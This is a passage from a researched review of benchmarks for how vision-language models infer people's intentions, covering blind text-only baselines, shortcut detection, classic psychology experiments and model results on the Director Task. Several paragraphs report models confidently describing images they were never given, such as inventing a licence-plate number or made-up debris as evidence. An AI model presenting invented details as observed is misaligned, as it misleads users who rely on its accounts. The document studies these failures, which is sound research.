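| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 | 22.9 |
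| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 | 19.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.7 | 23.9 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 | 17.9 |

After this correction, images contribute more than text in three of the six rows. Even without it, Gemini 3 Pro's gain from images is larger than its blind score on both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, which contradicts the claim about every pairing. These counts come from a later step of the study and may reflect separate runs. Even so, all six blind scores are well above chance, so the text alone helps a lot.

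Models also often describe pictures that nobody gave them. Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about missing images, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave a number for a Texas licence plate. This weakens the evidence from models' explanations on IntentBench. When GPT-4o wrote that the person in the fish tank appeared to have cleaning tools, it may have seen them, but a model could produce the same sentence from the words "To clean the fish tank" alone.

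The way researchers remove the image also affects the baseline. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, and better in five, than when they didn't mention the missing image. A baseline measured after telling the model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much the model can get from the text.

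### Free answers are harder to guess

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. The models answered in their own words, and another model checked each answer against a list of required points. One question asks why a man in green isn't crossing the road when nothing blocks his path. The reference answer is that he has stopped to photograph a marching band. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that he was accompanying the parade.

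The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the pictures and videos, it scored 6.6%. On questions about social understanding, which include people's intentions, beliefs and social roles, it scored 46.1% with the pictures and videos and 4.8% without them.

GPT-6 Astra answered each of the 522 questions three times without the picture. It passed 67 of them at least once, but only four on all three attempts. Guo and colleagues attribute most of these passes to guessing on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. The results fit this explanation, since a model guessing at random between two answers would pass all three attempts on only about one in seven of the questions it passed at least once. That would be nine or ten of the 67, more than the four observed.

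Some questions still contained clues, such as one about what process had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". The blind model answered that the process was a flood or mudflow, and invented uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence.

The results differ from those in *Mirage* partly because of the instructions. Guo and colleagues told the blind model not to guess if it lacked information, while the prompts in *Mirage* required an answer. GPT-6 Astra's blind score would probably have been higher if they had told it to guess. But a model has much less to guess from when a question has no options. Without its options, the noodle question is just "What do the people in the picture intend to do?", which nobody could answer without seeing the picture.

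Free-form answers don't solve the problem of ambiguous scenes. Guo and colleagues kept only 15.1% of the 3,466 questions annotators drafted, and reviewers had to agree unanimously on each answer. Like IntentBench's 80% rule, this requirement removes scenes that people interpret differently.

### Training a blind model on the test's own text

An ordinary blind run measures what a model can already guess, but it can miss patterns in the test that a model could learn, perhaps from similar questions in its training data. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that designers look for these patterns by training a text-only model on the test itself before they release the test.

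The researchers split the questions into five parts. They train the model on the questions, options and answers in four parts and test it on the fifth, then repeat the process with a different part held out each time. The model never sees a picture or trains on the questions it is tested on. If its score rises after training, it must have learned something from the other questions that helps it answer the held-out ones.

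The table gives results for Qwen2-7B, a small text-only model. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, the score measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and layout in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
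| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates, which left patterns in the answers. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is two. CV-Bench has 64 questions about whether books or some other object is closer to the camera, and the answer is the books in 60 of them.

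Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from MMMU's text, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly relied on prior knowledge of the subjects. The IntentBench ladder item seems similar, because a model can answer it correctly from knowledge of what ladders are for.

IntentBench may also have a pattern that a model could learn, since the correct answers to its published items tend to sound like purposes. But with 100 items, each round of training would use only 80, so the method would probably detect only simple patterns. A small gain wouldn't prove that a test has no such patterns, because a stronger model might find more.

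These patterns can matter a lot when a model trains on questions similar to those in the test. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small video model, on 10,000 questions that they generated with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement didn't depend on seeing the video. IntentVLM may have improved in a similar way by training on IntentQA's questions.

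Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the larger vision-language models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### Concept hacking

Li and colleagues used another method, concept hacking, to look for shortcuts on CoreCognition. They made matched pairs from 45 of its questions by altering each picture so that the same question had the opposite answer.

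For example, one original picture shows a bridge that extends into the sea. It looks narrower in the distance but is the same width throughout. In the altered picture, the bridge really does get narrower. GPT-4o still explained the narrowing as an illusion, apparently because it was repeating a familiar explanation instead of checking the picture.

Each pair has four possible outcomes. Li and colleagues interpret them in terms of core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people have from early childhood.

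| Original picture | Altered picture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | The model used a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | The model lacks the knowledge and was right by accident |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the knowledge |

Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures but worse than chance on the altered ones. Others did the reverse. Most beat chance on both but did worse than people. Li and colleagues conclude that as models grow, they rely more on shortcuts or keep the same gaps in knowledge instead of moving towards real understanding.

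That is a strong conclusion from only 45 pairs, since the margin of error on a score of 50% is about 15 points either way. Random guessing would also get both versions of a yes-or-no question right a quarter of the time, so success on a single pair means little. And a model can fail on an altered picture because it doesn't detect the change, even if it understands the concept.

Li and colleagues also plot each model's average accuracy on the original pictures against its average on the altered ones, but these averages don't show how often the model got both versions of a picture right. A model that scores 70% on each set could have answered both versions correctly in 40% to 70% of the pairs.

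Almost certainly, none of the 45 pairs concerns intentions. In a short summary of the same experiment, *Evaluating Vision Language Models Through Concept Hacking*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that the pairs cover nine "low-level" abilities. CoreCognition has 12 concepts, and the researchers class three of them as high-level (intentionality, tool use and mechanical reasoning), which leaves nine. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about whether models use shortcuts to answer questions about people's intentions.

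### How large is the problem in IntentBench?

The noodle and ladder items show that IntentBench has this problem, but Gao and colleagues don't report a blind score, so we don't know how common it is.

The larger models they tested may have scored higher because they interpret pictures better, or because they know more about what people usually do with fans and ladders. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one vision-language model with and without images. On MMMU, using a larger language model raised the score without images by more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, scores without images stayed flat as the models grew, and the gains came from vision.

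A blind run on IntentBench would take little compute, because it has only 100 questions, and would still be fairly informative. Suppose a model got 85 right with the pictures and 50 without, and five of those 50 were questions it missed with the pictures. The gain from the pictures would be 35 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

Even a high blind score wouldn't prove that models ignore the pictures, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that models never use images. A model might guess without the picture that the woman is cooling her noodles, but still base its answer on the fan's direction when it has the picture. People can guess the answer too, and whether their use of background knowledge should count as a shortcut is a separate question. In the example above, the model needed the picture for at least 35 of its 85 correct answers, but it may have used it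 for all of them.

To focus on questions that models can't answer blind, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the images. This filter is crude, since three random guessers would between them get 58% of four-option questions right, but all three models had failed to answer the remaining questions from the text alone. With the images, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right, so it was clearly using them. On MicroVQA it got only 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 seems to have kept choosing wrong answers suggested by the text even when it could see the images.

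Matched pairs of photos would test this more directly for intentions. Researchers could photograph the woman again with the fan turned towards her face and her noodles pushed aside, while keeping the same question and options. The correct answer would change from cooling the noodles to cooling herself, so a model that ignored the picture couldn't reliably get both right.

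## How do psychologists test the understanding of intentions, and what differs?

Many psychology experiments on how people understand actions use matched scenes, like the two photographs of the woman with her noodles. Researchers change one feature of a scene and check whether observers interpret it differently. Because they learn from comparing the versions, they don't always need to know which interpretation is right.

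Some experiments use scenes in which no interpretation of intentions can be right. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed people a film of moving cardboard shapes, which have no intentions. Earlier research on how we perceive other people had mostly examined whether our judgements are correct, but Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of a scene lead us to a particular judgement.

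### Stories about moving shapes

The film lasts about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle (the "house"), part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked a first group of 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story.

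Experimenters told a second group of 36 women to treat the movements as the actions of people, then asked them questions. The women agreed much more on some questions than on others.

| Question | Most common kind of answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of person is the big triangle? | Aggressive, bad-tempered or a bully | 97% |
| Why did the disc go into the house? | For protection, or to get away from the fight | 92% |
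| What did the big triangle do when it was in the house with the disc? | Chased, trapped or attacked it | 75% |
| Why did the two triangles fight? | They were two men fighting over a woman | 50% |

Another 30% attributed the fight to the big triangle's character. Viewers of the film therefore mostly agree about some purposes and disagree about others. The same is probably true of many photographs. Everyone might agree that people on a ladder want to reach an air conditioner, but not on whether they want to repair or install it.

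Some of the questions were leading, since "Why did the two triangles fight?" assumes that they fought. But in the first group, which got no such hint, everyone except the woman who wrote about geometry also reported a fight. Of the 14 women in that group who indicated why the disc entered the house, 11 said it was hiding or taking shelter.

A third group of 44 women saw the film backwards. All but two still saw people, but their stories varied far more. One woman described a man struggling with Fate, another a prisoner escaping his executioner, and a third a couple arguing over their child. In one scene of the original film, the big triangle moves behind the other two shapes, and almost everyone saw it chasing them. In the reversed film, the big triangle is in front, and four women thought the other two were chasing it, while five thought it was leading them. Their interpretations fitted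 the rest of their stories. One woman who saw a chase thought the big triangle was a coward, and one who saw it leading thought it was a good businessman trying to sell the others his idea or his house.

The results from playing a film backwards are good evidence that people interpret a movement partly by what comes before and after it. They are weaker evidence about which details matter, because reversing a film changes the order of every event at once. They also come from a single film, and another film might have produced much more or much less agreement.

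### Tests for babies and toddlers

Babies can't describe what they see, so researchers often measure how long they look at it. In a habituation experiment, a baby watches the same event repeatedly until they lose interest, then sees changed versions of it. If babies look longer at one version than at another, they presumably find it more different from what they saw before.

The psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998 to study how babies understand reaching. Babies watched an actor reach for one of two toys placed side by side. Once they lost interest, Woodward switched the toys' positions. The actor then reached either along the old path, which now led to the other toy, or along a new path to the same toy as before.

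Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped a new toy than when her arm took a new path. They didn't show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern for the human reach. Many laboratories have since repeated the basic finding. In later work with the same method, three-month-olds looked equally long at both events.

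Woodward's result suggests that when a person reaches for a toy, babies treat the toy as more important than the path of the reach. It doesn't show that they think the person wants the toy. Babies see hands holding things every day, so they might have learned to link a hand with the object it grasps. They would have had less chance to learn such a link for an unfamiliar object used in place of the hand.

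Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, argued that a baby who understands an agent's goal should expect the agent to do something new and sensible when the situation changes. In their experiment, 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a shape take a detour around a barrier to reach another shape. The researchers then removed the barrier. Babies looked longer when the shape took the same detour again than when it went straight to the other shape, even though the detour was the movement they had already seen.

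The "intentional stance", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Babies may not need to take this stance to pass the barrier experiment. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a simpler account from Gergely's group, in which a baby relates an action to a goal and to the obstacles in the way. The goal is just a place or object, and the baby doesn't have to attribute any beliefs. The experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts because it never includes a situation where the moving shape would have false or incomplete information about its surroundings.

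By 18 months, children can show what they think through their actions. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children of this age with five objects his laboratory had built. One was a small dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard on both ends. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart. Another ten watched him try three times, and each time one of his hands slipped off the end. With the other objects, he missed a button with a stick or dropped a loop beside the prong it was meant for. He gave no sign of failure in his words or face. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

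The children who had seen only failed attempts completed the intended acts about as often as those who had seen the adult succeed. The first group couldn't have been copying the finished act, because they had never seen it. In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers made the same slipping movements on the dumbbell, and children who watched it did not pull the dumbbell apart.

Two more groups of ten saw neither the acts nor any attempt at them, although in one group the adult handled the objects. Much like a blind baseline, these groups show how often toddlers pull a dumbbell apart without evidence of what anyone wanted. The task also has no answer options, so a child can't succeed by ruling out implausible ones. But an attempt can still draw attention to the relevant parts of an object, and Meltzoff left open whether children of this age regard mental states as causes of behaviour.

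The adult in this experiment only pretended to try to pull the dumbbell apart, and let his hand slip on purpose. The correct answer was the intention he was acting out, which Meltzoff relied on adults finding easy to recognise. In the benchmarks VAGUE and O-IN-Bench, a written plan similarly specifies an intention that no real person had.

### One odd action in three settings

In the experiment closest to IntentBench, Brass, Schmitt and colleagues (2007, *Investigating Action Understanding*) showed adults clips of a woman doing ten everyday things in an odd way, such as turning on a light with her knee. Each clip had three versions. In one, she was carrying a heavy stack of folders and couldn't use her hands. In another, her hands were empty. In the third, she was holding one light folder and could easily have freed a hand.

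The single folder helps detect whether an observer has learned a crude rule that someone who is holding something has a good reason to use her knee. This rule works for the heavy stack and for the empty hands, but not for the single folder. A separate group of 15 people rated how plausible the action was in each version.

Another 15 people watched the clips in a brain scanner. Each clip lasted about seven seconds, and people saw all 30 four times, for 120 trials. Their only task was to spot occasional extra clips that stopped before the movement finished.

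Brass and colleagues tested two theories of how we understand actions. According to the simulation theory, we match an action we see to our own way of doing it, perhaps with the help of mirror neurons, brain cells first found in monkeys that are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. According to the inferential theory, we work out which goal would make the action sensible in the circumstances.

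The superior temporal sulcus is a groove along the side of the brain that earlier studies had linked to social perception. It was most active when the woman's hands were empty, less active with the single folder, and least active when her hands were full. The researchers found no difference in areas that they took to contain mirror neurons. They concluded that people understand unusual actions mainly by inference, but said that simulation might be enough for familiar actions in familiar settings.

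The direct evidence for inference is limited. Nobody in the scanner had to say what the woman was doing or why, so the extra activity could reflect surprise or closer attention. The lack of a difference in the mirror areas doesn't show that they were inactive, because they could have been equally active in all three versions. Brass and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the regions directly. In two of three comparisons, the effect of the setting differed significantly between a region linked to inference and the mirror area.

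Gao and colleagues cite this study as an example of work that explains action understanding as mental simulation. But the study argued nearly the opposite for unusual actions, the kind that make up IntentBench.

The knee clips would also be hard to turn into IntentBench items. The answer to "What does the woman intend to do?" would be "to turn on the light" in all three versions, so a model could get every item right without using any information about her hands. A better question would be why she is using her knee. Another example from Brass and colleagues avoids the problem because the setting changes the likely intention. A man leans towards a doorbell with his forehead. If he is carrying heavy bags in both hands, he is probably ringing the bell. If his hands are free, he might be reading the name under it or trying to amuse a child. A pair of photographs could test whether a model's answer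 changes with the setting.

### Stories with no correct answer

Psychologists who study aggression often use short stories in which someone causes harm but the reason is not given. A child might hear that a classmate's ball hit them in the back during break, and then say whether the classmate did it on purpose or by accident. Kenneth Dodge and others have used such ambiguous provocations since about 1980 to measure hostile attribution, the tendency to see hostile intent in behaviour that could be innocent. On average, aggressive children choose the hostile reading more often than other children do, although the link is modest.

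These stories have no correct answers, because the writer never decides what the classmate intended. A child who chooses the hostile interpretation in six of eight stories scores 75%. This score describes how the child tends to interpret other people rather than how accurate the child is.

Researchers need ambiguous stories to measure how children differ. If 95% of children thought that a story described an accident, researchers would learn almost nothing about those differences. A story that divides children evenly is much more useful, but it would have about a 0.2% chance of passing IntentBench's 80% rule with 22 people.

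Researchers can add versions of the story in which the intention is clear, such as one where the classmate visibly trips before letting go of the ball. A child who still says "on purpose" may have missed the clue or given it too little weight. If the child says "on purpose" only when the story is ambiguous, they are using the available evidence but interpreting the ambiguity differently from others.

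In the IntentBench picture of a child in a chair, GPT-4o chose a hostile-sounding reading, while the answer key gives a kind one. A single item can't show whether a model tends to choose the more hostile reading of such scenes. To test that, researchers would need a set of pictures that people also find ambiguous, and they would have to record whether each answer is hostile or kind, as well as whether it matches the key.

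### Working backwards from an action to a goal

Two people can watch the same event, reason equally well and still reach different conclusions. Inverse planning, which uses Bayes' rule to infer a goal, explains how. In the version by Baker and colleagues, the surroundings are part of the formula:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with this goal would act this way in this place. The second is the prior, or how likely the goal was before the person did anything.

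Suppose a man leaves a building, and he is equally likely to be heading for a café on the left or a station on the right. He steps to the left. Someone going to the café would do this with a probability of 0.8. Someone going to the station would do it with a probability of 0.3, perhaps to get round a crowd. We multiply each destination's starting probability by the probability of the step, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the café and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the station. Dividing each by their total of 0.55 gives new probabilities of about 0.73 for the café and 0.27 for the station. If he takes another step to the left, we repeat the calculation starting from these new probabilities.

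| | Café | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Before he moves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one step to the left | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| After a second step to the left | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The second step counts as much as the first only if each is separate evidence of his goal. If the crowd is wide enough to need two steps, someone going to the station who has taken the first will almost certainly take the second, so the second step adds much less evidence.

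Suppose another observer knows that four out of five people who leave this building go to the station. She starts with a probability of 0.2 that he is going to the café. After the first step, this rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.40, so she still considers the station more likely, while the first observer considers the café more likely, and neither has made a mistake. After the second step, her probability rises to 0.64, and both observers agree that the café is more likely.

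A child whose classmates often pick on him may reasonably start with a higher prior for hostility, and so read an unclear provocation as deliberate. This is one possible explanation of hostile attribution, but the stories alone don't show whether a child's prior fits his experience.

The figures of 0.8 and 0.3 are made up for the example. Baker and colleagues calculated such probabilities by assuming that an agent tries to reach its goal at the lowest cost but sometimes chooses a worse move. In their mazes, a step up, down or sideways costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. The probability of a move is proportional to

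e^(β × value)

where the value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal after choosing that move. A higher β means a more consistent agent. If one move leads to a total cost of 5 and the only alternative leads to a cost of 6, an agent with a β of 2 will choose the cheaper move 88% of the time. With a β of 0.5, it will do so only 62% of the time, and its choices will reveal less about its goal.

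In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. Goal A was in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, rose from the bottom of the maze and stood in the way. All 99 animations paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point.

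Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with the predictions of three versions of inverse planning and one simple rule. The table gives the correlations.

| What the model assumes | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The agent can change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The agent can have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
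| The goal is whatever the agent last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last row is a shortcut that involves no planning and uses only the latest movement, yet in the first experiment its overall fit came within 0.01 of the best model's. If the researchers had reported only overall fit, readers would have had little reason to prefer inverse planning.

Some of the mazes were designed to distinguish inverse planning from the simple rule. In these, the dot went around the end of the wall although it could have gone through the gap. Its latest movement fit A and B equally well, so the simple rule rated them about the same. But the gap was the shorter way to B, so a dot heading for B would probably have used it. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts. A benchmark could likewise include items on which a known shortcut gives a different answer from reasoning about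 intentions. A few of these can be more informative than hundreds of items on which the answers match.

The close fit is to answers averaged over 16 people. If 11 of them were certain of A and five were certain of B, the average would be about 0.69 to 0.31, the same as if all 16 people had given those probabilities. The averages show that the group's answers follow Bayes' rule closely, but are weaker evidence that each person's answers do.

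Inverse planning is also harder to apply to a photograph than to a maze. Gelpí and colleagues point out that researchers using it have often had to list the possible goals by hand, and that it works best when there are few possible goals and actions. The maze had three marked goals and nine possible moves. For the woman with a fan on her chopsticks, someone would have to think of the possible purposes and estimate how likely each would be to produce this arrangement. IntentBench's options already list the purposes, which is a large part of that work.

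More recent research uses scenes closer to ordinary social situations. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. A program assigns each figure one of 36 goals, such as moving an object to a corner or keeping the other figure away from it, whereas the cardboard triangles had no goals. The figures also differ in size and strength, and can get stuck behind barriers or pull an object in opposite directions.

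The 200 people who watched the 100 test animations identified the right goal 78% of the time. Despite the errors, their answers were very consistent as a group. When the researchers split people into random halves, the two halves' average answers had a correlation of 0.92. An answer key based on the most popular interpretation would probably have hidden some of these errors.

Ying and colleagues also built a model that simulates what would happen under different combinations of the figures' goals, relationship and strengths, and keeps the combinations that best reproduce the animation. The goals came from a small, fixed set. The model did about as well as people in three of the four kinds of situation. In the fourth, where the two figures competed for the same object, it identified 59% of goals and people identified 76%, partly because it misclassified competition as an attempt to hinder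 the other figure.

### Realism and control

Gao and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Gomez-Marin and others for the criticism that psychology experiments are too artificial, but the criticism is much older. In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) argued that researchers should sample situations as well as people, so that their results apply to the conditions people live in. He admitted that doing this fully would take research projects on a scale unknown in experimental psychology.

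The maze experiments support the criticism. Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens with goals, and marked the possible goals with letters. In ordinary life, we have to notice that someone has a goal, pick out the objects that matter and think of possible goals ourselves. An observer could do well in the maze experiments without being able to do any of this. People also use their knowledge of things like noodles, fares and gutters to understand one another, and an experiment that leaves out this knowledge may leave out much of the ability it is meant to study.

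The case for using controlled scenes is equally strong. Two real scenes differ in hundreds of ways, so when an observer gets one right and the other wrong, we can't tell which difference was responsible. When Gergely and colleagues removed the barrier, they could attribute the change in babies' looking to its absence. Natural scenes also contain clues that let an observer answer correctly without thinking about anyone's mind. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that faces, dialogue and familiar settings give models such shortcuts. They found that nine recent VLMs attributed less intention to animated triangles than adults typically do. Baker and colleagues argue that simple shapes still give people a strong impression of purpose, and that situations in a maze can have the same underlying structure as real ones.

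An experiment can be both controlled and realistic. Brass and colleagues filmed a real person in ordinary rooms and changed only what she was carrying. Meltzoff's toddlers watched a live adult across a table and then handled the objects themselves, which is arguably more lifelike than choosing between four captions for a photograph. Realistic pictures also aren't necessarily representative. IntentBench's scenes are real, but Gao and colleagues chose them for their oddness, so they are far from the sample of everyday situations that Brunswik wanted. To test perspective-taking, Gao and colleagues adapted a controlled laboratory test, the Three Mountain Task.

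The two kinds of test also differ in how many responses they collect for each scene. Baker and colleagues collected ratings from 16 people for each of 99 animations, so they could see how opinion was divided on each one. IntentBench has a similar number of pictures, but each model's score is based on one answer per picture. That is enough to estimate how often a model agrees with the answer key, but not to learn much about how it interprets any particular scene.

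| | Laboratory experiments | Scene benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Usually one chosen feature, such as a barrier or what someone is carrying | Nearly everything, from one item to the next |
| What researchers measure | Looking time, actions, ratings, descriptions or brain activity | Usually the share of answers that match a key |
| Role of ambiguity | Often part of what they study, so they create or remove it on purpose | Often a reason to rewrite or drop an item |
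| Source of the right answer | A script, a program or a calculation of the most sensible action; some tests have no right answer | Usually annotators' judgement, checked against other people's; sometimes a script or simulator |
| Realism | Ranges from cardboard shapes to a live adult | Mostly real photographs and videos, but often only a moment or a short clip |
| Number of trials | One film for Heider and Simmel, five objects per child for Meltzoff, 120 clips per person for Brass and colleagues | From 100 questions in IntentBench to 16,297 in IntentQA, often with one answer per model |
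| Inference allowed | Changing this feature affects how a group of people interprets or responds to the action | This model gives the keyed answer at a certain rate on scenes like these |

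## How do models do on the psychologists' own stimuli?

Several research groups have given VLMs stimuli that psychologists designed for people, such as moving triangles and human figures made only of dots. These contain few of the familiar objects and settings that could help a model guess what people in a photograph intend. Most models have done badly on them, although some recent ones did well on a version of Woodward's reaching experiment. The failures are hard to interpret, partly because researchers usually have to change an experiment before running it on a model.

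### Triangles that coax and tease

Zhang and colleagues gave two psychology tests to nine VLMs from 2026 and shortly before. The first test uses 12 silent clips of about 20 seconds each. In four of them, two triangles drift at random. In another four, one triangle chases or follows the other. In the remaining four, which Zhang and colleagues call the theory-of-mind clips, one triangle tries to influence what the other thinks or wants, for instance by coaxing it out of a box.

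Each model described what happened in its own words. Each description received a score from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles, and a score from 0 to 3 for how well it matched the animators' intended story.

On the theory-of-mind clips, the models averaged 2.31 for intention, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in a 2002 study by Fulvia Castelli and colleagues. For fit, the models averaged 0.94 and the adults averaged 1.7. No model reached either adult average. The models attributed only slightly more intention in these clips than in the chasing clips, where they averaged 1.97. They did better on the random clips, averaging 0.92 for intention and 2.57 for fit, so they weren't attributing intentions indiscriminately.

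The adults watched moving triangles, but the models saw 16 numbered stills arranged in a grid. In a 20-second clip, the stills are more than a second apart, so the grid could miss a quick nudge or a hesitation. Zhang and colleagues compared the grid with real video on three clips, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the scores were about 86% similar. But three clips are very few, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't one of the nine models in the study.

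Some models seem to have had trouble reading the grid as a sequence. Intention scores were expected to be highest for theory-of-mind clips and lowest for random clips, with the third kind in between. None of the nine models produced this order when the stills had no numbers, but five did when the stills were numbered. The average for the theory-of-mind clips hardly changed, though, rising from 2.25 to 2.31.

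Zhang and colleagues also showed four of the models the stills in reverse order. On the theory-of-mind clips, the average for intention went from 2.65 to 2.56, and the average for fit from 1.08 to 1.06. (The four models' individual intention scores average 2.44, so the 2.65 probably comes from a slightly different calculation, but the change is small either way.)

The steady intention score isn't very surprising. When Heider and Simmel played their film backwards, nearly everyone still saw people in it, so human viewers might also attribute plenty of intention to reversed triangles. The steady fit score is more informative. A triangle that coaxes another out of a box does something quite different in reverse, so a description of the reversed stills should fit the original story less well. The models' descriptions apparently depended little on the order of events, although their fit scores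 were already too low to fall much further.

The same four models also saw a single still from the middle of each clip. Their intention scores fell to 1.96 on the theory-of-mind clips and rose from 0.98 to 1.48 on the random ones, so the difference between the two kinds of clip shrank from 1.67 points to 0.48. Seeing several stills therefore helped the models, mainly by giving them a better idea of which triangles were moving aimlessly.

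### Who scored the descriptions?

Human raters scored the adults' descriptions, but three smaller language models scored the VLMs' descriptions. Zhang and colleagues first tested these judges on 14 published examples, and all three scored every example within half a point of its published score. That is reassuring, but the examples may have been in the judges' training data, and no person scored the nine VLMs' descriptions.

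The judges' instructions affected the results. An early version told the judges what people typically score on each kind of clip. Zhang and colleagues removed that information because it made the comparison with people partly circular, and the models' average score for intention then fell from 2.46 to 2.31. This drop is small compared with the two-point gap between models and adults, so the judges would have to be very harsh to explain the whole gap.

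The models may also have been able to attribute more intention than they did. They were asked what happened in the animation, in a prompt that avoided mentioning thoughts or purposes. "The large triangle moves towards the small one" is a true answer, and a model that has learned to describe images literally might tend to give it. Heider and Simmel told one of their groups to treat the shapes as people. Giving models the same instruction would show whether they are unable to infer intentions or just leave them out of their descriptions.

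Another weakness is that each model's score on the theory-of-mind clips comes from only four clips, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between models and adults is more reliable because all nine models scored below the adults, but it could also partly reflect something peculiar to those four clips.

### Acting on what someone else can see

The second test adapts the Director Task, which the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000. The model sees coloured blocks on a table, with a figure called the director on the far side. An upright partition hides one block from the director but not from the model. Suppose the blocks are small, medium and large, and the partition hides the large one. If the director says "move the largest block to the right", he must mean the medium block, because it is the largest he can see.

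Zhang and colleagues used 12 such scenes. They asked each model which blocks the director could see and, separately, which block to move. In a third, two-step question, the model had to say what the director could see and then choose a block. The table gives the results alongside the intention scores from the triangles.

| Model | Intention score, theory-of-mind clips (0–5) | What the director sees (of 12) | Which block to move (of 12) | Which block to move, two-step question (of 12) |
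|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the models were right 71.3% of the time about what the director could see but only 12.0% of the time about which block to move. Gemini 3.0 Pro made 12 of the 13 correct choices of block, and the other eight models together made one in 96 attempts. Picking a block at random would have been right about a third of the time. The models did worse because in 78% of all cases they made the egocentric error of choosing the hidden block, which fitted the instruction from their own side of the table.

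People make the error too. In a related experiment with real objects, adults reached for the wrong object in this way 24% of the time and young children 52% of the time.

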